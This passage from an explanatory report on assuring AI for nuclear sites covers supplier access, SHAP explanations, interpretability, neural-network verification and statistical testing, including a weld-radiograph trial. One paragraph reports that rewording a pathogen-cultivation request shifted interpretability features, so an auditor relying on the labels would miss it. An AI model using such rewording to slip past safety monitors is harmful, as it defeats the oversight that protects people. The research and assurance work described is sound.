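Tests and operating experience can support much of this argument when development records are thin. The claims about present and future behaviour resemble those in Adelard's mock AI case. Adequate documentation is harder to produce for AI, though. The maker of a pressure transmitter can state the correct output for any pressure in its range, while the supplier of a corrosion model can describe its performance only statistically, over a defined range of drums and photographs.

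### Commercial-grade dedication in the United States

US operators justify bought equipment through commercial-grade dedication. According to *Dedication of Digital COT Components for Use in U.S. Nuclear Industry* (Arndt, 2019), this process aims to provide reasonable assurance that a commercial item will perform its safety function. An operator can then treat it as equivalent to an item made under a nuclear quality programme.

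The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, adapted the process for software in its *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (1996). Engineers first work out what the item must do, what it must not do and how it could fail. From this they choose its critical characteristics, the properties they have to verify before accepting it. These include physical properties such as size and software version, and aspects of performance such as response time and behaviour when the power fails. Another is dependability, which covers the quality built into the software and the supplier's arrangements for reporting problems.

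The engineers can verify these characteristics in four ways:

- Test and inspect the item.
- Survey the supplier's design and quality practices.
- Inspect the work at the supplier's premises while it is under way.
- Review the performance record of the supplier and the item.

No single method is enough for digital equipment. EPRI expected many devices to need testing, a supplier survey and a review of the performance record. It also pointed out that dedication does not improve a product, so if the product has a critical shortcoming, an operator may be unable to dedicate it at any cost.

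US operators can now replace part of this work with a certificate. The NRC (2022) endorsed, with clarifications, an industry guide on using IEC 61508 certification to support acceptance of commercial digital equipment. According to an NRC presentation, the guide is meant to let operators rely on certification instead of surveying the supplier themselves. The UK also accepts certificates as part of independent confidence building, but ONR wants to see the evidence behind them.

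Certification is less likely to help with the learned part of an AI product because, as the IAEA notes, IEC 61508 discourages the use of AI. A dutyholder offered a certified AI product should check whether the certificate covers the accuracy of the model's answers or only the electronics and the conventional program.

### How far these methods carry over to AI

The UK's approach to smart devices takes advantage of their relatively simple functions. A pressure transmitter converts one measurement into one signal, whereas a model processing even a small photograph receives thousands of pixel values. A dutyholder therefore cannot assume that the amount of evidence that is enough for a smart device will be enough for AI.

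**Questionnaires and audits.** Many Emphasis questions apply to AI without change, including those on version control, staff competence and predictable response times. Others do not fit the trained model. One is whether the manufacturer divided possible inputs into groups that the software should treat alike, to test examples from each. For a pressure transmitter, the groups might be pressures below, within and above its range. A developer can group drum photographs by lighting or camera angle, but a model that handles one dimly lit photograph correctly may fail on another.

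An AI questionnaire would also need questions about where each set of photographs came from, who labelled it, how the labellers settled disagreements, and whether the developers used the test photographs to choose between models. If they trained 50 models and kept the one with the best test score, that score probably overstates how well the model will do on new photographs.

EPRI notes that inspectors cannot verify the built-in quality of existing software by watching the supplier at work, because development is already over. Likewise, inspectors can watch a supplier copy a finished model's parameters onto a device, but they learn nothing about its training by doing so. If the dutyholder commissions a new model or fine-tunes an existing one, its assessors can audit the work while the developers are still choosing data and setting some aside for testing.

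**Static analysis** still applies to the program that runs the model. For example, if a new camera sends larger photographs than the program expects, the extra pixels could overwrite another part of the computer's memory. Static analysis can find this fault before anyone installs the camera, but it cannot find wrong scores caused by the model's parameters.

The program itself may be difficult to analyse. ONR expects the dutyholder to validate the compiler, restrict the code to a safe subset of the programming language and keep any automatic optimisation simple and provably correct. But AI products often use large general-purpose libraries and complex optimisation to speed up calculations. For a small static model, a supplier may be able to write a short program that performs only the necessary calculations. This would be far easier to analyse, but the dutyholder would have to test the new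 program as well, because small differences in rounding can change some scores.

**Independent testing.** Statistical testing carries over well because it requires a copy of the product but not its code. The main difficulty is knowing the right answers. Engineers testing a pressure transmitter can apply a known pressure and calculate the correct output, but to test a corrosion model, somebody has to inspect each drum by a more reliable method. The test photographs also need to be ones the model was not trained on. If the supplier will not disclose its training data, the dutyholder can use photographs taken after the supplier froze the parameters.

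**Operating history.** A good record elsewhere, often called proven-in-use evidence, is attractive because a popular product may have run for millions of hours. EPRI's conditions for relying on such a record are that it is documented, covers enough units and years, shows good performance, and comes from a similar version in similar use. The IAEA says credit for software's operating history is usually limited to the exact version under assessment, or earlier versions whose differences the operator can justify. Emerson's customers have installed 8 million Model 3051 transmitters since 1988, but Emerson has updated the product four times and Adelard assessed only a revision released in 2012.

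This condition is hard to meet when a supplier retrains its model regularly, because the operating record largely has to start again each time.

Hours of operation can also be misleading. The IAEA notes that when software acts only under particular conditions, the number of times it has acted matters more than the time it spent waiting. A thousand copies of a corrosion model running continuously for a year would accumulate 8.76 million hours, but if only 200 of the drums they examined were corroded, the record would contain only 200 opportunities to miss one. The record would also be of little value unless someone checked the drums independently, because misses would otherwise go unreported.

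Participants in the 2023 trial thought that proven-in-use evidence could still help with robots containing AI, which may have many hours of industrial operation. ONR and the Environment Agency describe this evidence as an option for production excellence where the reliability claim is low. A robot's factory record might support claims about its motors and conventional controller, but it would provide much less support for claims about an AI component that the supplier had retrained to work in a radioactive glovebox.

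### Why coding practice still matters

The same participants expected AI software to be difficult to substantiate, but still thought it important to follow good coding practice such as IEC 61508. Faults in the program can undermine a good model. For example, if the program swaps the red and blue values in each photograph, rust looks blue and the model may score corroded drums as sound. The program does not crash, so a search for run-time errors may miss the fault. Good practice gives developers several chances to catch it, because they have to specify the data format, test the program against that specification and have someone else review the work.

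Good version control also helps show that the parameters on site are the ones the supplier tested. But following IEC 61508 when writing the program does not give the model itself a safety integrity level (SIL), and ONR and the Environment Agency note that earlier attempts to assign one to AI failed.

Adelard expects commercial products to contain more code written by large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Assessors will therefore need to find out how the supplier reviewed and tested this code, even in a smart device that runs no AI.

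### What to agree before buying

A dutyholder usually has most influence over a supplier before signing a contract. EPRI recommends finding out early whether a supplier will support a survey and commit to reporting problems. Nuclear sites are a small part of most suppliers' market, so it can help to pay suppliers for their time and agree to protect their confidential information.

The dutyholder's contract with the supplier should state which records assessors can examine, where and for how long. The regulator may also need access. The supplier may not have developed the product, so the dutyholder may also need agreements with the original developer and any firm that supplied data or a base model. The dutyholder should secure the right to test the product as extensively as it needs to.

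In an escrow arrangement, a neutral third party keeps a copy of the supplier's material and releases it if, for example, the supplier goes out of business. For AI, the deposit should include the parameters, because retraining may not produce an identical model. It should also include the code, compiler, libraries, settings and any data that the supplier can lawfully deposit. Somebody should rebuild the program from the deposit and check that it gives the same scores as the installed product. Escrow helps with future maintenance, but the dutyholder still needs inspection rights to obtain evidence for its initial safety case.

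The supplier should give notice before it changes the parameters, code, libraries, compiler or hardware, and the dutyholder should be able to refuse the change and keep the version it assessed. The IAEA warns that a manufacturer's suppliers may replace a conventional component with one of the same size and function that contains software. A supplier could similarly add AI to an existing product, and such changes can be easy to miss, so the contract should require notice of that too. For a cloud service, the supplier should commit to keeping a named version available for a stated period.

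**Data provenance.** The supplier should record where its data came from, when and with what equipment it was collected, who labelled it, and whether the supplier had the right to use it. These records can make tampering easier to detect. The contract should prohibit the supplier from training on the dutyholder's test photographs, because they would then no longer provide an independent test.

The supplier should promptly report faults that other customers find, including patterns of wrong answers. It should identify the affected versions and the conditions in which the faults occurred, so the dutyholder can tell whether its own site is at risk.

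To negotiate these terms and judge what the supplier provides, the dutyholder has to be an "intelligent customer", the nuclear industry's term for an organisation with enough in-house knowledge to specify the work, oversee contractors and take responsibility for the decision. UK operators often hire outside experts to assess smart devices, but the IAEA explains that the operators themselves weigh the evidence, the gaps and the compensating work. Operators do not expect a product to comply with every clause of Emphasis, so somebody has to judge which departures are acceptable.

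For AI, that person has to understand both data and the plant. A data scientist may see that most of the training photographs came from one camera, while a waste engineer knows that the site's oldest drums are in a building with a different camera. ONR and the Environment Agency expect AI expertise to come from outside the nuclear sector at first. A dutyholder is not an intelligent customer if it relies on one contractor to supply the model and another to approve it, and cannot question either.

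### When the supplier refuses

ONR may accept a Class 3 smart device without access to its source code if the operator carries out a broad range of other checks, such as additional dynamic testing. For Class 2, statistical testing may be appropriate if the operator has made every reasonably practicable attempt to obtain the code and justifies why it could not reasonably do more. ONR describes no similar allowance for Class 1.

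These allowances depend on the operator being able to test a simple device thoroughly, so they give only limited support for accepting a closed AI product. If the supplier withholds the source code, the dutyholder cannot analyse the program but can still collect evidence about the model's accuracy. However, even good test results may soon be out of date if the supplier will not provide a fixed copy or guarantee the version. If a dutyholder has to choose what to press for, a fixed version and freedom to test it may be more useful than permission to read the code.

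The dutyholder can first ask for narrower access, such as having an independent assessor examine the records at the supplier's premises. If that fails, it can compare other products. EPRI notes that a more expensive product may cost less overall if its supplier has better development practices, because the operator has less extra work to do. The dutyholder can also claim less for the AI in the safety case, by giving it an advisory role or adding independent protection that works even when the AI is wrong. If the remaining evidence still does not support the claim, the dutyholder should not use the product for that function.

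## What can be learned from inside a trained model

Even with full access to the corrosion model, a dutyholder cannot tell from its parameters which drums it will get wrong. Researchers have developed other ways to study a trained model. Explanation methods estimate how much each input contributed to an output. Interpretability research looks for meaningful patterns in the model's internal calculations. Formal verification proves mathematically that the output stays within a limit for a defined set of inputs.

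### The missing link between intent and behaviour

Training a model does not follow the usual path from requirement to design to code. Nobody writes detailed requirements for the model's internal parts, so there is nothing to check them against, and Adelard finds that this rules out many of the usual verification steps.

The training data takes the place of detailed requirements, and it may not match what the designers wanted. For example, a model meant to find corroded drums should also find those that have rusted only under the lid. If the people labelling the photographs could not see that rust, they will have marked those drums as sound, and the data will specify the wrong behaviour. Adelard considers such mismatches likely. A dutyholder with full access can look for them by counting how many photographs show each type of drum and by asking a second person to relabel a sample. These checks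 cover only the training data, and the model may have learned something different from what the data specifies.

A deliberately tiny network makes the difficulty easier to see. Instead of a photograph, it takes two measurements of a drum's surface, each between 0 and 1: *r* for redness and *t* for roughness. It has two hidden units, which are intermediate results between the inputs and the score:

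h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *r* + *t*)

h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *r* − *t*)

score = 0.5 h<sub>1</sub> − 0.5 h<sub>2</sub>

The "max" replaces any negative result with zero. A drum with *r* and *t* both at 0.5 scores 0.5, and the site inspects every drum that scores 0.25 or more.

No number in these formulas corresponds to a requirement. The 0.5 in front of h<sub>2</sub> affects the score of every drum that is redder than it is rough, and it can't be interpreted without the other parameters. If a corroded drum with *r* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.1 scores only 0.1, the site misses it. Changing the 0.5 to 0.25 corrects this error by raising the drum's score to 0.3. But it also raises the score of a sound drum with red paint (*r* = 0.8, *t* = 0.1) from 0.1 to 0.275, so the site now inspects that drum unnecessarily.

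In a model with two hidden units, an engineer can work out which other drums a correction will affect. Adelard considers predicting the effect of retraining infeasible for all but the simplest models. Developers have to repeat all the tests after each correction, and Adelard thinks they can never expect to remove every error. It also warns that a model's output can vary erratically between tested inputs.

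### Scoring which inputs mattered

The most widely used explanation methods are SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output and a reference output, and divides it among the inputs using Shapley values, which come from game theory. For input *i* out of *n* inputs, the value is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ f(S ∪ {*i*}) − f(S) ].

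Here S is any group of the other inputs, including the empty group, and f(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have reference values. The value φ<sub>i</sub> is the average change in the output when input *i* switches from its reference value to its actual value, over every order in which the inputs could be switched.

In the tiny network, a sound drum with *r* and *t* both at 0.1 scores 0.1, and a drum with both at 0.5 scores 0.5. To explain the second score, we can use the sound drum as the reference and switch its values to 0.5 one at a time. If redness switches first, the score stays at 0.1, and roughness then adds 0.4. If roughness switches first, it adds 0.2, and redness then adds another 0.2. Averaged over the two orders, redness contributes 0.1 and roughness 0.3, so roughness looks like the main reason for the score.

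The choice of reference can reverse this conclusion. If the reference is a drum that is equally rough but not red (*r* = 0.1, *t* = 0.5), which scores 0.3, redness contributes 0.2 and roughness contributes nothing. Both calculations are correct, but an operator who sees only a bar chart may not know which reference it uses. For photographs, SHAP programs have to estimate the averages because there are too many pixels to try every group of them.

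Adelard doubts that current AI can meaningfully explain why it produced a particular output. It makes a partial exception for models such as decision trees, which are easier to follow. A small tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that an engineer can read and compare with the requirement. If the tree performs well enough, it may be easier to justify than a neural network with an added explanation method.

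Work on falsified reactor signals provides some of the strongest evidence that explanations can help. In a replay attack, an attacker substitutes old, genuine readings for current ones to hide what is happening in the plant. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) describes a model that reconstructs reactor signals and flags those it reconstructs poorly. Because noise, a faulty sensor or a change in operation could also cause a poor reconstruction, the researchers adapted the explanation method SHAP to signals that vary over time, to identify which sensors' readings were false and for how long.

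*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) applies a similar method to reactor data in which some signals have been falsified. In its test data, falsified signals contributed negatively to the model's error, while genuine signals contributed close to zero. The researchers knew which signals were false, so they could check the explanations. They caution that an anomaly is not necessarily an attack and that someone has to interpret it further.

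These results do not contradict Adelard. An engineer can use the scores to find a suspicious sensor, then compare it with another instrument. Because the engineer can check the explanation independently, it is useful even if it does not fully account for the model's reasoning. A score that highlights part of a drum photograph is harder to check if someone has to open the drum to find out whether it is corroded.

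Experiments on whether explanations help people make decisions have had mixed results. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) cites one in which SHAP improved trust and the accuracy of decisions about sales forecasts. In another, SHAP and LIME made a model easier to interpret but did not significantly improve trust or performance. In a third, on predicting incomes, SHAP had no significant effect on trust or behaviour. Greater trust does not in itself improve safety, because an operator who trusts a wrong score may be less likely to question it. A dutyholder that wants credit for explanations would have to show that its own operators catch more of the model's mistakes when they have the explanations than when they don't.

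Most explanation methods were also designed for users other than operators. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) notes that the numbers and plots from SHAP and LIME suit model developers and data scientists. Using them to decide whether to replace a worn tool takes expertise that a workshop may not have. A control room could have the same problem. Adelard recommends first establishing who needs an explanation and why, since an operator deciding whether to accept a score needs different information from an investigator auditing the data.

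Language models can produce a chain of thought, a written explanation that sets out steps towards an answer. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) asks whether this text demonstrates the rationale for the answer or only makes the process more traceable. The text is itself an output of the model, so it too may be plausible but wrong.

For now, explanation methods are probably most useful during development. If a method gives its highest scores to an old style of warning label in photographs of corroded drums, the model may have learned to recognise the label instead of the rust. The developers can then add photographs of sound drums with the same label. A dutyholder can cite this search, and the errors it uncovered, as evidence of good development. But a few hundred sensible-looking explanations do not show that the model has learned no other shortcuts.

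### Looking for meaningful features

The hidden units in the tiny network are easy to interpret. The second, for example, measures how far redness exceeds roughness. In a large network, one unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to separate these mixed responses into features people can name.

One common method is to train a second network to imitate part of the original model, with only a few of the second network's units active at a time. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) calls the second network an interpretable replacement network. Researchers label each of its units by the inputs that activate it. The labels describe the replacement, so they are informative about the original model only if the two behave alike.

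Ladner and Althoff tested replacements for five open language models, including GPT-2. They reworded sentences while trying to preserve the meaning, then compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured the overlap as the number of features the two lists shared, divided by the total number of distinct features across both lists. If two lists of 20 share 10 features, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

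For one GPT-2 replacement, swapping a single word for a synonym reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, which corresponds to eight or nine shared features. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05, or about two features. Another type of replacement for the same model did better, with overlaps of 0.70 for the synonym and 0.38 for the rephrasing. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated features about pathogens, but after a small change of wording the main features concerned workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the feature labels would have stopped the original request but allowed the reworded one.

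Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which predicted a different next word for 21% of the single-word changes. Ladner and Althoff also trained new replacements to be easier to verify, and the largest mismatch they could not rule out fell by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive every change they considered.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies findings for a whole neighbourhood of inputs instead of a single sentence. It does this for the attention calculations, which combine information from different words, in the first two of GPT-2's 12 layers. The model has 124 million parameters, and the tests used five samples for each of the two layers.

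These studies concern language models, and an image model might behave differently. A dutyholder would need comparable tests on its own model before relying on any feature labels. Until then, it can use the labels to come up with tests. If a feature in the corrosion model appears to respond to handwriting, testers can photograph the same drums with and without handwritten notes. The results would be evidence for the safety case whether or not the label was right.

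### Working out a bound by hand

Formal verification starts with a set of inputs and a limit on the model's output. A verification tool tries to prove that no input in the set produces an output outside the limit. If one does, the tool may find it and report it as a counterexample. If the tool finds neither a proof nor a counterexample in the time available, the result is inconclusive.

The tiny network can be verified by hand. For the drum with *r* and *t* both at 0.5, if each measurement could be wrong by up to 0.1, the true values could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The aim is to prove that the score never falls below 0.25 anywhere in that range, so that the site will always inspect this drum.

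The first step is to find the range of each sum. The smallest possible value of *r* + *t* is 0.4 + 0.4 and the largest is 0.6 + 0.6. The smallest possible value of *r* − *t* is 0.4 − 0.6 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.4. Replacing negative values with zero gives the ranges of the hidden units:

| | Range of the sum | Range of the hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| h<sub>1</sub>, from *r* + *t* | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
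| h<sub>2</sub>, from *r* − *t* | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |

The score is lowest when h<sub>1</sub> is as small as possible and h<sub>2</sub> is as large as possible, and highest in the opposite case:

lowest: 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

highest: 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.6

The score therefore cannot fall below 0.3, which proves the claim. The proof covers every combination of *r* and *t* in the range, including those nobody has tested.

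But the bound of 0.3 is loose, because the network's lowest score in this range is 0.4. The bound could be reached only if *r* were 0.4 in the first hidden unit and 0.6 in the second, but both units receive the same measurement. If the site raised its threshold to 0.35, it would still inspect the drum, but this calculation could no longer prove that. In larger networks, the bounds can get looser with each layer until they are useless.

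Better methods keep track of how the values depend on each other. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) describes one that carries a geometric shape called a zonotope through the layers instead of separate ranges. Another replaces each hidden unit with a straight line. When *r* − *t* is between −0.2 and 0.2, h<sub>2</sub> is never greater than 0.5(*r* − *t*) + 0.1. Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

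score ≥ 0.25*r* + 0.75*t* − 0.05,

which is at least 0.35 in this range, just enough to meet the higher threshold.

Considering two cases separately gives the exact answer. If *r* is at least as large as *t*, the score equals *t*. If *r* is smaller, h<sub>2</sub> is zero and the score is 0.5(*r* + *t*). The score cannot fall below 0.4 in either case. But each hidden unit that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce about 10<sup>15</sup>. The best tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting into cases, and split only where the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

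### What current tools can prove

An annual competition tests these tools on the same problems and comparable hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams took part, with 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

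These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Task of the network | Parameters | Property | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | Output meets a condition over a range of inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | Prediction is stable, moves in the right direction or stays in an expected range | 62 of 62 |
| Classifying images with a small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Classification survives small changes to the pixels | 123 of 200 |
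| Classifying images in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | Classification survives small changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |
| Classifying images with VGGNet16 | 138 million | Classification survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

The networks that predict component life are probably the most relevant to nuclear sites, because they use sensor readings to estimate when a part will need maintenance. In some of these problems, up to 16 of the several hundred inputs could vary by between 5% and 40%. Of the 62 solutions, 45 were proofs and 17 were counterexamples. An engineer could use the counterexamples to find weaknesses in the model.

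The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every problem for VGGNet16 but struggled with vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller, whose calculations are harder to bound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had filtered out most of those with counterexamples, so the set would rarely expose a tool that wrongly reported a proof. ACT gave 10 incorrect or unsupported results elsewhere in the competition.

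Many of these proofs also cover only very small changes. In one set of problems, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a camera on a working site might shift. Larger changes are harder to prove safe, and a model trained to make proofs possible may be less accurate. One network in the 2026 competition classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the tool could prove that the answer was right and would stay so if every pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

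Tools can sometimes prove that a property holds in every state in which a system is meant to operate, but usually only for small networks. The competition included 12 such control problems, with two to six state variables and up to about 4,000 parameters, and the best tools solved them all. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how engineers can use the winning tool to check that a controlled system stays stable or never enters an unsafe region.

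Such a proof needs a mathematical model of the plant as well as the network, because each control action changes the network's next input. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that calculating all the states a system could reach becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. Industry often simulates a sample of cases instead, which is practical for larger systems but guarantees nothing about the cases that weren't simulated. The calculated set of reachable states may also be much larger than the real one, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports was a frequent problem with early methods.

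Nuclear examples are scarce, and the clearest comes from fusion. *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation* (2025) tried a tool called Marabou on networks that calculate the equilibrium of the hot plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion machine. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used the same tool on networks that detect faults in satellites, a task similar in some ways to monitoring a power plant, and measured how far an input could change before the output became unstable. A nuclear dutyholder could adapt the properties that both studies checked, but neither study establishes that a network is reliable enough for a fission plant.

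Proving properties of a complete large language model is not yet practical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. A model that uses 50,000 different word fragments has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible inputs that are only 10 fragments long. A checker with access only to inputs and outputs might have to try all of them to prove a property. Tools that analyse the model's internals can avoid this, but Ladner and Althoff say that these tools do not yet scale to a complete language model. A dutyholder could therefore not expect to prove that an AI system for summarising plant documents will never leave out a warning.

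### Using a proof in a safety case

A proof can be stronger evidence than any number of tests, but only for the property and inputs it covers. If the corrosion model wrongly scores a photograph of a corroded drum as sound, a tool may still prove that small changes to the pixels will not alter that score. This proof shows only that the score is stable, so somebody has to establish the correct score separately.

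Engineers also have to describe the relevant inputs mathematically. This is easy for a range of temperatures or a change in brightness but difficult for "a drum behind a scratched window". CEA-List's *Verification of neural networks* notes that existing languages for specifying a network's expected behaviour can express more than the tools can check. The 2026 competition introduced a richer format that can describe several networks in one problem. In principle, a dutyholder could use it to ask how far a retrained model's outputs can differ from its predecessor's.

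The verification tools are complex programs and can contain faults. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the organisers attributed 955 incorrect or unsupported results to Agate, an unfinished tool, and 94 to NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The winner had one. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", which usually means that AI wrote most of it. The organisers hope to require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check, but the competition does not yet do so. Until then, a dutyholder could run two tools from different teams and investigate any disagreement.

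The network that the tool analyses may also differ from the program on site. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a score very close to a limit could fall on the wrong side of it. The dutyholder can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than it needs. It also has to show that the installed program performs the same calculations as the network in the proof, much as the analysts at Sizewell B compared the source code with the contents of the chips. *Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code* (Lopez Miguel, 2023) describes checking a neural network controller at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, both with network verification tools and directly in the code of the industrial computer that runs it.

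With these gaps closed, a proof could support a specific claim about the AI component, for example that a small controller will never request more than a certain valve opening while its sensor readings stay within stated ranges. Guidance from the University of York suggests that the wider system could also check during operation whether an input falls inside a verified region (one covered by a proof), and rely more on the model when it does. For a model that looks for corrosion in photographs, each verified region might contain only tiny variations on one picture, so few new photographs would fall inside any of them. The dutyholder would still need statistical testing to estimate how often the model is wrong about the drums it will inspect.

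## Testing the model and putting a number on it

Statistical testing estimates how often a model is wrong, even if nobody can explain its errors. Testers run the finished model on a random sample of the inputs it will receive in service, compare each output with the right answer and count the failures. UK assessors already use this method for reactor protection software and smart devices. The calculation is the same for AI, but the assumptions behind it are much harder to satisfy.

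### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a dutyholder wants to claim that a model fails on no more than a fraction *p* of its inputs. If the true failure rate were exactly *p*, each test would succeed with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests would all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A worse model would be even less likely to pass them all. For a confidence level *C*, the dutyholder needs enough tests to bring that probability down to 1 − *C*:

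(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole number. At 95% confidence, the results are:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. The 5,000 simulated demands at Sizewell B, if all had succeeded, would have supported the required figure of 1 failure in 1,000 demands at 99.3% confidence. Engineers could run those on a test harness, but supporting the same figure for a corrosion model might mean inspecting 2,995 drums by hand.

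The 95% means that a model with a failure rate of *p* or worse would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a model that passed has a failure rate below *p*. Repeated attempts weaken this protection. If developers test ten unacceptable models separately, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

Some models attach their own confidence score to each output. Adelard finds little evidence that these scores match the probability that the output is correct, and advises against relying on them in operation.

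### Where the assumptions break down

The formula works if the tests are independent, come from real operating conditions, use the same model that will go into service, and have known right answers. All of these conditions are hard to meet for image and sensor models.

Photographs tend to come in groups, so they may not be independent tests. Ten photographs of each of 30 drums would support a failure rate of 1 in 100 if all 300 were independent. But if unusual paint makes the model misread one photograph of a drum, it will probably misread the other nine. At worst, the ten photographs of each drum amount to a single test, and the set supports a failure rate of only about 1 in 10. Similarly, a thousand sensor readings taken one second apart in a steady plant may contain little more information than one reading.

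The test inputs should also have the same mix of conditions as the inputs the system will receive in operation. Developers often split one collection of data into a training set and a test set, but Adelard warns that both sets then share the collection's weaknesses. Its example is a medical model that learns to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the abnormal scans. If the test scans come from the same collection, the model will do well on them by recognising the name instead of the abnormality. Data from the site are more representative, but they contain few plant faults or broken sensors, the conditions in which a safety function may matter most.

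A test result applies only to the model tested. Adelard notes that even changing the order of the training data can significantly affect a retrained model.

Establishing the right answers is often the most expensive part of a test. For most AI applications, a person has to label each input or judge each output, which Adelard considers impractical at scale. People also make mistakes. Suppose inspectors find 90% of defects, roughly the figure in the 2023 structural inspection trial, and the test set contains only the defects they found. A model that detects 90% of these might detect only 81% of all defects, because it could miss every one that the inspectors missed. Cutting a weld open would reveal defects more reliably, but it would destroy the weld.

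When an AI's output changes what happens next, nobody may ever find out whether the output was right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor that makes a vehicle brake. A safe stop does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts can use recorded data to simulate what would have happened without braking, but the answer depends on the simulation. Similarly, if a nuclear site replaced a pump because an AI predicted a failure, the site would not learn whether the old pump would have failed.

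### The weld-radiograph trial

One application in the sandbox that ONR ran from September 2025 to March 2026 shows what a modest numerical target involves. Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building Hinkley Point C, were considering using AI to interpret radiographs of welds. Radiographers currently examine these for pores, wormholes (long gas cavities) and places where the metal has not fused, because a defective weld could leak radioactive material. ONR estimates the potential benefit at about £20 million for a typical new power station project.

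One AI component would sort the radiographs into "cleared" and "with defects", and another would sort the defects into "acceptable" and "actionable". A radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect but only periodically review cleared ones. Both models are static, and the developers are building them in-house. The target is to detect 90% of actionable defects at 95% confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard.

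Here a failure is a missed defect, and *p* is 0.1. The model can therefore meet the target by finding 29 out of 29 defects. If the dutyholder wants to allow one miss, it needs a larger test. With a true miss rate of 10%, the probability of at most one miss among *n* defects is

0.9<sup>*n*</sup> + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

This first falls below 5% when *n* is 46, so 45 out of 46 also meets the target. The same method gives the larger tests below, along with the chance that a better model would pass:

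| Misses allowed | Defects needed | Chance of passing if the model detects 95% | Chance of passing if it detects 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 88% |
| 3 | 76 | 47% | 93% |

A model that detects just over 90% of defects will nearly always fail the test. To have a good chance of passing, developers need a model that detects well over 90%, a large test set, or both. They also have to choose the size of the test in advance. If they plan to use 29 defects, see one miss and then extend the test to 46, a model with a 10% miss rate has about a 7% chance of passing at one stage or the other, instead of less than 5%.

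The target has to apply to the two components together, because either can cause a miss. If the first detects 90% of actionable defects and the second correctly classifies 90% of those, the system catches only 81%. Each would need to achieve about 95% for the system to catch 90%.

A good overall result can also hide a weakness on one type of defect. Suppose a test set contains 40 pores and 6 fusion defects, and the model finds them all. Finding all six fusion defects supports only the claim that the model misses no more than 39% of them. Showing 90% detection separately for pores, wormholes and fusion defects would take at least 87 defects, and more if the dutyholder also wanted separate figures for different sizes.

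### False alarms against misses

A program that reported an actionable defect on every film would find 29 defects out of 29. It would meet the detection target but save no work, because the radiographer would still have to review every film. The dutyholder therefore also needs to know how often the model raises a false alarm on a sound weld.

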